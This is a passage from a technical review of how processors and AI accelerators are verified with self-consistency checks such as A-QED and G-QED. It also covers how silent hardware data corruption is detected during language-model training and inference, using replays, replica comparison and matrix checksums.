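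To cover branches, their software inserts such statements into logical templates such as "if P and Q are true, then P is true", where P and Q can be any of the arithmetic identities. It translates the combined statement into instructions, including jumps where the logic requires them, and a model checker searches for a case where the result is not "true".

The identities have to hold in the processor's arithmetic, not just for ordinary integers. Li and colleagues illustrate the translation into instructions with the statement that if x + y is positive and y + z is negative, the product of the two sums is negative. This is true for integers but can fail for 32-bit numbers, because the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a product. If the sums are 65,536 and −65,536, the product is −2³², whose lowest 32 bits are all zero, so a correct processor would fail the check. A tautology-based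 check is sound only if someone has verified that each identity still holds under this kind of overflow.

Li and colleagues tested TIUP on 20 anomalies in two open-source processors, BIRISCV and RIDECORE. Nine were single-instruction anomalies, and the other 11 depended on several instructions. TIUP detected 19 of the 20, while Symbolic QED and S²QED each detected the 11 that depended on several instructions.

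The researchers had not inserted two of those nine faults. BIRISCV has no exception for division by zero, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is optional, and RIDECORE is an unfinished demonstration that lacks division instructions. Without these two, the scores are 17 and 11 out of 18. The researchers implemented only the basic form of Symbolic QED. An enhanced version checks where branches lead, but it also misses a branch that goes wrong in both sequences.

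The longest TIUP search took less than 988 seconds, while the longest searches with the other two methods took more than an hour and a half. Each tautology limits which instructions the checker has to consider. However, when several tautologies exposed the same anomaly, Li and colleagues counted only the fastest search.

TIUP missed one anomaly that both other methods caught. The processor misread an instruction's input as 0, but none of the chosen tautologies failed. Li and colleagues claim that missed faults do not occur when a processor satisfies all the universal properties, but this result shows how much detection depends on which properties an engineer selects. They leave finding a minimal set of properties that covers all of a processor's behaviour to future work.

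### Equivalent programs

The same three researchers and a fourth colleague developed a second remedy that stays closer to QED. *SEPE-SQED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the duplicate instruction with a short program that should have the same effect. For example, the processor can subtract b from a by flipping every bit of a, adding b, and flipping every bit of the result. In the usual binary representation of negative numbers, flipping the bits of 5 gives −6. Adding 3 gives −3, and flipping the bits again gives 2, which is 5 − 3. If the SUB instruction wrongly adds, it gives 8, and the comparison fails.

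Software finds these programs automatically. It selects a few components from a library of 29, and a solver connects them into a candidate program. A second solver query checks whether the candidate matches the original instruction for all inputs. There are more than 1.3 million ways to choose six components from the library with repetition, so the software tries the most promising combinations first. This halved the average search time compared with an earlier method. The software also gives priority to programs that do not contain the instruction under test, since they are less likely to share its faults.

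The equivalent programs need extra registers for intermediate results. On a processor with 32 registers, the method uses 13 for the originals, 13 for their partners and six for temporary values. The QED module feeds the equivalent programs into the processor in place of the duplicates.

Li and colleagues inserted 13 single-instruction faults into RIDECORE, each affecting a different instruction. The new method found all of them, taking from about 77 seconds to 57 minutes per fault, while Symbolic QED found none. Both methods found the faults that depended on several instructions in a similar time overall, and the new method sometimes produced a shorter failing trace.

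The method still needs a written description of what each instruction does, because the solver uses it to establish that a program is equivalent to SUB. This description covers the instruction set, so engineers can reuse it for every processor that implements that set. It leaves out pipelines, stalls and timing, which make design-specific properties laborious to write.

Li and colleagues claim that the method can detect every kind of design fault that changes the architectural state. Thirteen inserted faults in one processor are limited support for such a general claim. It is also easy to construct a counterexample to some of the individual checks. Many processors subtract by flipping the bits of the second number and adding, with an extra 1 fed into the adder as a carry. For ordinary addition, the carry is 0. Suppose a designer accidentally inverts this carry signal. Every sum is then 1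 too high, and every difference is 1 too low.

The table shows how four checks would respond to this fault and to an ADD that always subtracts. Bold type marks a mismatch. The XOR, OR and AND instructions combine two numbers bit by bit, and neither fault affects them.

| Values compared | Correct processor | ADD always subtracts | Inverted carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3, computed twice | 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 9 and 9 |
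| (5 + 3) − 3, and 5 | 5 and 5 | **−1 and 5** | 5 and 5 |
| 5 − 3, and the flip-add-flip program | 2 and 2 | **2 and 8** | 1 and 1 |
| 5 XOR 3, and (5 OR 3) − (5 AND 3) | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | **6 and 5** |

The inverted carry passes the second and third checks because the errors in addition and subtraction cancel out. TIUP's identity x − y − z = x − (y + z) would miss it for the same reason. The fourth check exposes the inverted carry because it compares a subtraction with an instruction that does not use the adder. However, this check contains no addition, so it misses the ADD that subtracts. Semantically equivalent computations may not fail independently, so engineers have to consider which circuits the two sides share when they choose identities and equivalent programs.

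## How is the hardware that runs neural networks verified by self-consistency?

The QED checks for processors depend on an instruction set, which lists the operations and registers that programs can use. An accelerator is a circuit built for a few specific functions, such as encrypting data or running a neural network, and it often has no instruction set. According to *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020), engineers may lack a precise description of what an accelerator should do and may have to verify several versions of the same function, each designed for a different speed or energy budget. The designs also change quickly. *FireBridge* (2026), which presents a tool for testing accelerators together with their control software, estimates that updating a separate C++ model to match a changing design doubles the verification effort.

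A-QED (Accelerator Quick Error Detection) works with actions, the operations that an accelerator offers to the rest of the chip. A model checker sends the accelerator the same input twice in one stream and compares the results, without dividing the registers into two halves.

### Accelerators that treat each input separately

A-QED applies to accelerators whose actions do not interfere, meaning the result for one input never depends on the other inputs. Such a circuit can still be complicated. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an accelerator computes f(x) for a stream of inputs, which it sends in turn to four buffers, each feeding its own execution unit. A clock-enable signal should pause the whole design, but it is not connected to buffer 4. If a pause begins just as buffer 4 is about to send input 4, the buffer releases the input while the execution unit is paused and cannot receive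 it. After the pause, the unit gets input 8, and the accelerator returns f(input 8) instead of f(input 4).

Suppose the model checker sets inputs 1 and 4 to 7 and input 8 to 9. The accelerator then returns f(7) for input 1 and f(9) for input 4. If these differ, the accelerator has violated a property called functional consistency. For any two positions i and k in the stream,

if input i = input k, then output i = output k,

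where an input consists of an action and its data. The model checker chooses the data, the two positions and the timing of any pauses.

If an accelerator stops responding, it produces no second output to compare. A-QED therefore also checks a response bound, which requires the accelerator to accept new inputs and return each result within a number of clock cycles set by the designer. A separate single-action check, like the single-instruction check for processors, runs each action from the initial state and compares the result with a specification of that action.

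Singh and colleagues prove that the three checks together cover every functional fault if the accelerator can always return to its initial state. Suppose an input x gets a wrong result after a long series of other inputs. If the accelerator receives x at the very start, the single-action check guarantees a correct result. The accelerator can then return to its initial state and receive the long series, after which x gets the wrong result. This stream contains x twice with different results, so it violates functional consistency. In practice, the model checker may run out of time or memory before it reaches a stream that long.

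Singh and colleagues tried A-QED on a memory controller with about 98,000 gates, whose developers had kept a record of real faults. They had to leave out three of the controller's configurations because the actions in those configurations interfere. For the configurations they studied, A-QED detected every recorded fault and also some that simulation had missed, which they put at 13%. One of these had crashed an application after the controller passed its simulation tests. A-QED found it in one second, with a trace of six clock cycles. Setting up the checks took one person-day, compared with 30 for the simulation tests.

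### Checking a large design in parts

NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator for neural networks, has about 16 million gates. A-QED could not finish checking a single batch of inputs on it in 12 hours. In *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021) split such designs into sub-accelerators, each of which turns a batch of inputs into a batch of outputs for the next. In an encryption accelerator, for example, one part combines each block of data with a key, and another part encrypts the result.

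Engineers who verify a design in parts normally have to work out a separate property for each part, which can be very difficult, but functional consistency applies to every part unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that if all the parts are consistent and the whole accelerator passes its single-action checks, the accelerator is correct. Their proof uses a strict form of consistency, in which two runs that start with equal inputs and equal relevant state must end with equal outputs and equal relevant state. Relevant state means the stored values that can affect a result, such as an encryption key.

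A mismatch in one part does not prove that the whole accelerator is faulty. Suppose a part outputs either 3 or −3, depending on what it processed earlier, and the next part squares the number. The final output is 9 either way, so the accelerator is consistent even though the first part is not. Checking in parts is therefore complete but not sound. In the experiments, however, every failure in a part corresponded to a real fault in the accelerator.

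The check that needs the least computation places the same input at two positions in a single batch. Both positions share one starting state, so nobody has to identify which stored values are relevant. This check found every fault that comparisons between two batches found, and several they missed, often because their searches timed out. It would miss a fault that affects all positions in the same way.

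Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the method to 109 versions of various accelerators, the largest with more than 200 million gates. They divided NVDLA, a 16-million-gate design, into 89 parts. On 23 versions of NVDLA, consistency checks within a batch found 11 faults, taking a little over a minute per fault on average. Single-action checks found 12 faults, six of which the batch checks had also found.

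These NVDLA results are seriously limited because the researchers first translated the design by hand from a hardware language into sequential C, which removed its parallelism and pipelining. The translated version therefore could not contain faults in how operations overlap, which self-consistency checks are especially good at finding on processors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report a ninefold saving in effort for NVDLA, but they estimated the original effort from the dates of changes in its public code repository.

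### When earlier actions affect later results

Many accelerators keep values from one action to the next. *G-QED for Pre-Silicon Verification*, a set of tutorial slides by Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and Fadiheh, describes a small design that does this with one register, the accumulator. The SetVal action stores a number in it, MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the product to it, and OutGen outputs some function F of its value. OutGen must return F(8) whether a program stores 8 directly or stores 4 and then adds 2 × 2. If the accumulator holds 3 instead, OutGen should return F(3), but A-QED would report the difference as a fault.

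An engineer can avoid this false alarm by comparing only runs in which the accumulator holds the same value when OutGen reads it. Specifying when that read happens is hard because an accelerator may start new actions before old ones finish. The accumulator might hold 4 when OutGen arrives, 8 when OutGen reads it and 3 soon afterwards, and the clock cycle of the read depends on what else is in progress. In some designs, one action reads several registers in different cycles or the same register more than once.

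G-QED (Generalized QED) lets the accelerator become idle before the checker reads its registers, so the cycle need not be specified. Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues explain the method in *G-QED* (2023) with an accelerator adapted from a commercial design. The accelerator computes F(D) from an input D and multiplies the result by a stored factor. One action updates the Factor register, and another updates the Bypass register, which can switch off the multiplication. A third, the scaling action, produces the output, and its relevant-state registers are Factor and Bypass. Because F takes several cycles to compute, factor updates and scaling requests wait in separate queues.

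Each queue can hold 15 entries, but its "full" signal comes on too late, so a sixteenth entry overwrites the fifteenth. The fault appears only when a queue backs up, for example because the rest of the chip is slow to collect outputs. Holding Factor at a fixed value to make two runs comparable would hide the fault in the factor queue, because losing an update would make no difference.

G-QED instead has the model checker run three copies of the accelerator, each starting from reset:

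- The recording copy receives a sequence of inputs and finishes processing all of them. The checker then saves the values of its relevant-state registers.
- The busy copy receives the same sequence, followed by a pair of test inputs while earlier inputs may still be in progress.
- The rested copy receives a sequence that may be different and finishes processing it. It then receives the same pair of test inputs.

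The property to check is:

if the saved registers of the recording copy = the registers of the rested copy before the test inputs, then the output of the busy copy = the output of the rested copy.

The recording copy shows the register values the busy copy would have reached if it had been allowed to finish its earlier inputs. This works only if idle time between inputs does not change the results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that every design they studied met this condition.

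In one example of how the property exposes the faulty factor queue, 14 updates leave Factor at 2, multiplication is switched on, and F(D) is 10. The test pair sets Factor to 3 and then requests scaling.

| Copy | Inputs | Output, correct design | Output, faulty design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 14 factor updates, then idle | None; the checker saves Factor = 2 | None; the checker saves Factor = 2 |
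| Busy | The same 14 updates, Factor = 3, scaling request, Factor = 5, with no pause | 30 | 50 |
| Rested | Any sequence that leaves Factor at 2, then idle, Factor = 3, scaling request | 30 | 30 |

In the busy copy, the update to 5 is the sixteenth entry and overwrites the update to 3, so the accelerator multiplies 10 by the wrong factor.

The test needs a pair of inputs because a factor update produces no output. The scaling request produces an output that reflects the update and that the checker can compare. Checking the Factor register directly is difficult because the accelerator also sets it to 0 whenever it bypasses the multiplication, so the tenth update may not be the tenth change to the register. Processors don't need pairs because G-QED can treat all their relevant registers as outputs of every instruction.

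The soundness argument is the same as for processors, except that a correct output is a function of the inputs and the relevant state. Adding single-action checks and a response bound makes the method complete for designs that meet its conditions.

### Two AI engines that had passed verification

Chattopadhyay and colleagues evaluated G-QED on 44 designs that had already been checked with conventional methods. The designs were versions of 14 accelerators, accelerator components and processor cores. G-QED found all the faults those methods had found and 14 new ones, five in open-source designs and nine in industrial designs. The open-source designs included NVDLA's convolution buffer and accumulator, in which G-QED found three known faults and no new ones. The buffer was the largest design evaluated, with about 300,000 gates.

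The nine industrial faults were in two AI engines, AIE-A and AIE-D, a derivative with more features. Each has about 71,000 gates. Both had passed the company's final verification checks, which required simulation and formal verification together to exercise all of the code and all of the listed functions.

| Engine | Effort, existing process | Effort, G-QED | New faults found by G-QED |
|---|---|---|---|
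| AIE-A | 140 person-days | 13 person-days | 4 |
| AIE-D | 230 person-days | 8 person-days | 5 |
| Total | 370 person-days | 21 person-days | 9 |

Five of the new faults were in the implementation and appeared only after complex sequences of actions. In AIE-A, for instance, a sequence of 16 actions caused the engine to drop some of another action's inputs. G-QED found this fault within five hours and produced a trace 32 clock cycles long. Full coverage had not ruled it out, because tests can exercise every line of code and every function without producing this sequence.

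The other four faults came from specification errors that Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not describe. A self-consistency check could reveal such an error if, for example, the specification did not list a register that affects a result. Two runs that match on all the listed registers could then give different outputs.

G-QED reduced the effort about 18-fold, but the two processes did not check the same things. The company's simulation tests targeted everything the engines do, including whether each action computes the right value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit functional consistency with finding the nine new faults. Their 21 days include setting up G-QED, running it and tracing the faults to their causes, but they do not say how much of that time, if any, went into single-action checks. A company that replaced its existing process would need those checks too.

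G-QED may save more effort when a design changes. Setting it up took seven person-days for AIE-A but two for AIE-D. After designers fixed a fault, they could rerun the same checks with little or no extra work, while updating and rerunning the existing tests took up to 120 person-days.

### What a design must provide

G-QED needs no description of an accelerator's pipelines or internal timing, but the design must meet several conditions:

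- **Well-defined actions.** Engineers must be able to list the actions and describe how the accelerator receives inputs and returns outputs.
- **Observable architectural state.** The checker must be able to read the stored values that affect later results, and designers must identify them.
- **The ability to idle.** The accelerator must be able to finish its current work without receiving more, within a known time, and the pause must not change later results.
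- **Moderate size.** The design must be small enough for a model checker to search.

The size of AI hardware is a serious obstacle to verifying it by self-consistency. In *Quick & Thorough Verification of Processors and Hardware Accelerators*, Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues describe G-QED as thorough for designs of up to half a million gates and behaviours of up to about 100 clock cycles. They leave larger designs and faults that take trillions of cycles to appear to future work. The NVDLA design that Chattopadhyay and colleagues split into parts has about 32 times as many gates as that half-million limit. Their experiments did not include interfering accelerators, although their proofs cover them.

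Chip makers reach much longer runs by building prototypes from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to match a new design. In an April 2026 press release, Siemens quotes an NVIDIA vice president as saying that its prototyping system can capture trillions of cycles in days. A prototype can therefore reach faults far beyond the range of a model checker. However, it runs only the inputs engineers give it, while a model checker's completed search covers every possible input sequence up to its limit.

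Single-action checks are also harder for neural-network hardware than for simple integer circuits, because AI accelerators often use floating-point numbers. The tutorial slides list several precisions, five rounding modes and five exception flags that a check must handle. Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, sells a ready-made set of properties for checking floating-point hardware. According to the slides, full proofs were achieved only for restricted cases, and the rest have bounded proofs.

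### Finding the relevant state automatically

G-QED's results depend heavily on which registers the designers list as relevant. If the list omits a register that legitimately affects the output, the checker may report a fault in a correct design. If the list includes unnecessary registers, the checker compares only runs in which those registers also match, so it may miss a fault that appears when they differ.

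Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe their method in *Generating Architecture-Level Abstractions from RTL Designs for Processors and Accelerators Part I* as the first automatic way to identify architectural state from a hardware design. Each of their three algorithms lists every architectural variable but may also list others. Combining the algorithms can shorten the list.

*Automatic Generation of Architecture-Level Models from RTL Designs for Processors and Accelerators* (Zeng, Gupta and Malik, 2022) uses these lists to work out how each instruction changes the state. Its example is a circuit that loads a word and counts its non-zero bits. The word and the result are architectural because later instructions can depend on them, but the circuit's internal counter is not, because it restarts with each count. To isolate one instruction, the software models it as followed only by no-operations,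 then removes the details that do not affect its result.

Zeng and colleagues tested this approach on three processors, an encryption accelerator, and VTA, an accelerator for neural networks. The algorithms identified the architectural state of every design except VTA, whose state consists entirely of internal buffers. The approach also requires all parts of a design to run on the same clock (a single clock domain).

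Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest in *G-QED* that automatic extraction could reduce the manual work, but a faulty design may produce a misleading list. Suppose a mistake lets a leftover value in the pipeline corrupt later results. An algorithm could classify that value as architectural because it persists and affects those results. G-QED would then compare only runs in which the leftover values match, and might miss the fault. A designer would leave the value off the list because it is not supposed to affect later results. The list is therefore a small specification of what each result may depend on, but not of what the result should be.

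Evidence of wider industrial use is limited. The tutorial and the presentation by Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues both use the AI-engine study as their industrial example. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey that includes a case study of an NVDLA component, still lists suitable abstractions for accelerators and reliable ground truth among the unresolved problems.

### The chip and the software that runs on it

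G-QED checks a chip's design before manufacture, so it cannot detect damage that an individual chip suffers later. It also does not check the chip's programs. In an accelerator with several units, one unit may write data to a buffer for another to read. If the program does not make the second unit wait, that unit may read the buffer too early, even though the hardware works as designed. *AccelSync* (2026) presents a tool that checks programs for this kind of mistake. Ordinary simulation can miss such mistakes because it does not model when one unit's data becomes visible to another. The tool detected all 688 errors that its developers inserted.

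A trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, are inputs to the accelerator's multiplications and additions. Functional consistency requires the accelerator to produce equal outputs from equal inputs, whatever the numbers represent. If a model has learned to mistake one animal for another, a correct accelerator will reproduce that mistake.

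## How are silent hardware faults caught during AI training and inference?

A damaged circuit can make a correctly designed chip compute wrongly. This often causes silent data corruption, a hardware error that changes a result without a crash or warning. Facebook began investigating such errors in its data centres in 2018. Its 2021 paper on that work, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, describes processors that sometimes calculated incorrectly while programs kept running with the wrong values. The errors could recur on the same chip, so stray radiation did not explain them all.

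### How a damaged chip returns wrong numbers

Memory hardware usually stores extra bits with each value so it can detect a changed bit and often correct it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on training language models, notes that arithmetic circuits lack this protection. If a damaged multiplier returns 47 instead of 43, the rest of the chip cannot detect the error.

Evidence from training clusters points to lasting hardware damage as the main cause of silent data corruption. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that every incident their system detected at ByteDance came from a GPU (the accelerator most often used for training) on which they could reproduce the error. Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models*, name cosmic rays as the primary cause instead.

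Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from the same company. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of service. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked normal on the defective GPUs.

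A permanently damaged GPU may still give the right answer most of the time. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. One value in the result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

Silent hardware errors often change several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors when faults were simulated in a GPU's logic gates, a study that took more than three million simulator hours. Experiments that flip one bit at a time may therefore not resemble real faults.

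### How one wrong value reaches every machine

In data-parallel training, many groups of machines each hold a copy of the model, called a replica, and process different parts of the training data. Each group computes a gradient, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the model's error. The groups average their gradients, and every replica applies the same average before the next step begins.

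Suppose 1,000 replicas should each compute a gradient of 0.01 for some weight, but a faulty GPU in one of them returns 1,000. The average is about 1.01, roughly a hundred times too large. All 1,000 replicas apply this average, so they now share the same error (a common-mode error). Their weights still match, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

The first visible symptom of a silent hardware fault can mislead engineers, who usually suspect software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a GPU corrupted a calculation that assigned pieces of text to different parts of a model. The program crashed later, in correct code, because two arrays had different sizes. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, jumped in six of them, and not always at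 the same step.

### How often corruption occurs

The most commonly cited rate of silent hardware faults in Meta's fleet, about one in a thousand, comes from secondary accounts. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives it as a share of machines, while ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives it as a share of devices. ZenML contrasts it with a historical rate of one in a million for errors caused by cosmic rays.

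Reports on individual training runs give more direct evidence. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta attributed six of these to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The run used about 16,000 GPUs, so this is roughly one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

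Counting interrupted runs misses many silent faults because many corrupted runs continue. Lei and colleagues monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. The rate was about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, at which a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical problems or silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but some investigations took several days.

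Removing faulty hardware reduces the rate of incidents. Thirteen of ByteDance's 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the monitoring period. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that after Meta added AMD GPUs to its fleet, the rate of training failures also fell, to less than half its peak, as engineers dealt with silent data corruption and two kinds of memory fault.

### Training on healthy and faulty nodes

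Ma and colleagues measured how real hardware faults affect language model training. They obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy node. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model on the same data. Because the software fixed the order of operations, all healthy nodes gave identical results, and any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

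Errors accumulate during training, so the researchers ran the experiment at three levels. At the first two levels, they regularly overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy node's, which kept earlier errors from affecting later measurements.

| Level | Values overwritten on the faulty node | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual computations | The output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of each model layer | 12 of the 15 nodes made errors; on the worst, 2.9% of the values in one type of computation were wrong |
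| One training step | All the weights, after each step | The error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size |
| A training period of 2,500 steps | None | The loss was nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart |

The errors came in bursts, with long stretches of correct values between them. On one node, the average error among wrong values in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, reached nearly ten trillion times the correct value.

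At the third level, one node made no errors for 450 steps, after which its model quickly drifted from the healthy one. Most of the faulty nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only moves training onto a different path, and that the training process itself then widens the gap between the models.

Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the model's answers. Hardware errors changed more answers than that on only one node. On that node, the loss jumped near the end of training, and accuracy fell from about 91% to zero. Similar jumps on other nodes came earlier, and those models recovered.

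These results do not directly apply to large training runs. Each model trained entirely on a faulty node, while most hardware in a large run is healthy. The measurements also reduced the errors. One node produced a wrong gradient at every step in the second experiment but rarely erred in the first, probably because the first experiment's frequent comparisons left its accelerators less busy. All 15 nodes had failed existing tests, so the study does not cover defects that those tests miss.

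Ma and colleagues saw no jumps in loss when they trained models from scratch. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) did report brief jumps after faults were inserted while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The faults also caused invalid values that spread through the model and lasting changes to the weights. Recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful largely prevented the damage. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware, reports invalid values when training larger models.

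### Replaying steps and comparing replicas

Running an entire training job twice would double the computation, so operators repeat only selected parts. Google's system immediately replays any step with suspicious measurements, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It then compares checksums (short summaries of intermediate results) from each device to find the faulty one. This takes a few minutes, compared with many hours in earlier runs. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps overall.

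Replay can catch only errors that make a step look suspicious. In tests by Ma and colleagues, one of the nodes repeatedly corrupted gradients without visibly affecting the loss.

Repeating a computation also reveals an error only if the error does not recur in the same way. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed defective GPUs. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Comparing results with a second GPU exposes an error that recurs every time, but a very rare error may not occur in any practical number of replays.

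ByteDance's SDCHunter, developed by Zheng and colleagues, compares results from different machines. After a suspicious event, it divides the replicas into two halves, gives both the same data, and replays fewer than 100 steps. Wherever one group of machines passes results to the next, it compares hashes, which are short codes computed from those results. If the halves disagree and neither is clearly at fault, it compares them with a third set of healthy machines. Training can resume within an hour without the suspicious machines, and engineers then compare results in more detail to find the defective GPU.

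Comparing only the values that machines exchange added 4.3% to the running time, while comparing the output of every operation added 684%. Detailed monitoring also lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to changes in timing.

SDCHunter detected 91% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues inserted. They also report that it detected every confirmed defective GPU in production, but this is weaker evidence because SDCHunter itself appears to have found those GPUs. It would miss the same error occurring in every replica, which they consider unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently.

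Ma and colleagues suggest a way to check continuously that takes less computation. An extra replica would repeat the work of a different replica at each step and compare the gradients before they are averaged. In a job with 100 replicas, this would add about 1% to the computation, but it would check each replica only once every 100 steps.

The Laguna developers instead compare hashes of the replicas' weights at regular intervals. This requires little extra computation because the replicas should already hold identical weights. The comparison can detect a GPU that applies an update incorrectly, but not a bad gradient that has already entered the average. It also revealed programming mistakes, such as operations that ran in the wrong order, so a mismatch alone doesn't show whether hardware or software caused the error.

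### Duplicating only some operations

Developers can save computation by duplicating only the operations where errors do the most damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, inserted faults at different points in the training of two small language models. In the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, lasting damage came from faults in the calculation of queries and keys, which the model uses to determine how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. TrainSDC repeats this calculation and uses safeguards that need less computation elsewhere. It kept training close to normal while increasing running time by 1.65–6.76%.

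Training software also repeats some work to save memory. It often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. Aegis, the system that Lei and colleagues used to monitor ByteDance's jobs, records a short fingerprint of the results each time and compares the two. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. In one, a single bit changed while a value was in memory, and the memory's own protection did not report it.

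Both computations run on the same GPU, so this method misses an error that occurs identically both times. None of the incidents Lei and colleagues observed repeated consistently, though that may partly reflect how they looked for them.

### Periodic test programs

Operators can also test hardware when it is not in use. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study runs stress tests and a short training job with known correct results. Google runs similar checks on idle and spare machines. These tests do not slow training, but they take machine time and cannot cover every combination of operations and values that a real job may produce.

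Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines known to be faulty. The tests took hours and identified two, while Aegis identified all eight over repeated training runs. All eight had passed ByteDance's earlier screening, so this comparison understates how many defects offline tests catch overall. It still shows that a GPU can pass offline tests and corrupt a training run.

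### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which a system can check without repeating it. Let matrix A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let matrix B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its column sums are

(19 + 43, 22 + 50) = (62, 72).

The column sums of A are (4, 6). Multiplying these by B gives

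(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).

The two results always match in exact arithmetic. Adding up the columns of a matrix is the same as multiplying it on the left by a row of ones, written 1ᵀ, and matrix multiplication gives the same result however the factors are grouped:

1ᵀ(AB) = (1ᵀA)B.

If a faulty chip returns 47 instead of 43, the first column of the product adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. Together, the two sums locate the wrong value and show that it is 4 too high. If another value in the first column were 4 too low, the two errors would cancel out in the column sum, but the row sums would still reveal both.

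The check takes far fewer operations than the multiplication. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and each requires n multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2n³ operations. The column check requires about 4n², made up of n² additions to sum the columns of A, n² multiplications and n² additions to multiply the sums by B, and n² additions to sum the columns of the product. For n = 4,096, this is about 0.05% of the operations in the original multiplication. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also has to move data and save the information needed to investigate a mismatch. Aegis slowed training by an average of 2.35% when it ran checksums on every matrix multiplication along with the fingerprint comparisons. ByteDance checked only a sample of multiplications in production, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%.

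### Why small errors escape

Computers round most fractional numbers, so the two sides of a checksum can differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The bfloat16 format, common in AI training, keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers, so 301 becomes 300. In a column of 1,000 values in this range, rounding might typically change the sum by about 20. A fault that changed one value by 10 would be indistinguishable from this rounding error.

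A check therefore needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used a standard formula that reports an error only if the difference exceeds

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖,

where k is the number of products added to obtain each entry, u is the largest relative rounding error in one operation, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. This tolerance can be very generous. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of random numbers with a typical size of 1, stored in a 32-bit format, it is about 2,800. A typical entry in the product is only about 64, because positive and negative terms largely cancel. A single wrong entry would have to be off by more than 40 times that amount to exceed the tolerance.

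In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the check frequently reported errors on only one of the faulty nodes. Besides the tolerance, they suggest two possible explanations. The faults may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, or the check may have reduced the errors by leaving the accelerators less busy. With bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

Modern accelerators add up products in a 32-bit format before rounding the result to bfloat16. Aegis, by Lei and colleagues, calculates its checksum before this rounding, which makes the check more sensitive. In tests with inserted faults, the usual method reached a similar detection rate only when errors were about 10,000 times larger.

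When Aegis finds a checksum mismatch, it repeats the suspect part of the calculation on the same GPU and confirms a fault only if the result changes. This removes false alarms caused by rounding, but it could also dismiss a real fault that the checksum had detected, if the fault produces the same wrong result both times.

### Errors while a model is in use

Operators often convert a trained model's weights to small integers to save memory during inference. Integer arithmetic is exact unless a result is too large for the format, so the two sides of a checksum must match exactly. Errors that cancel in the sum can still escape detection, which *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) identifies as a limit of simple checksums.

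In the same paper, flipping a single high-order bit during a matrix multiplication in a medical language model changed the generated text for 85% of the questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. This figure counts any change in the text, whether or not it made the answer wrong.

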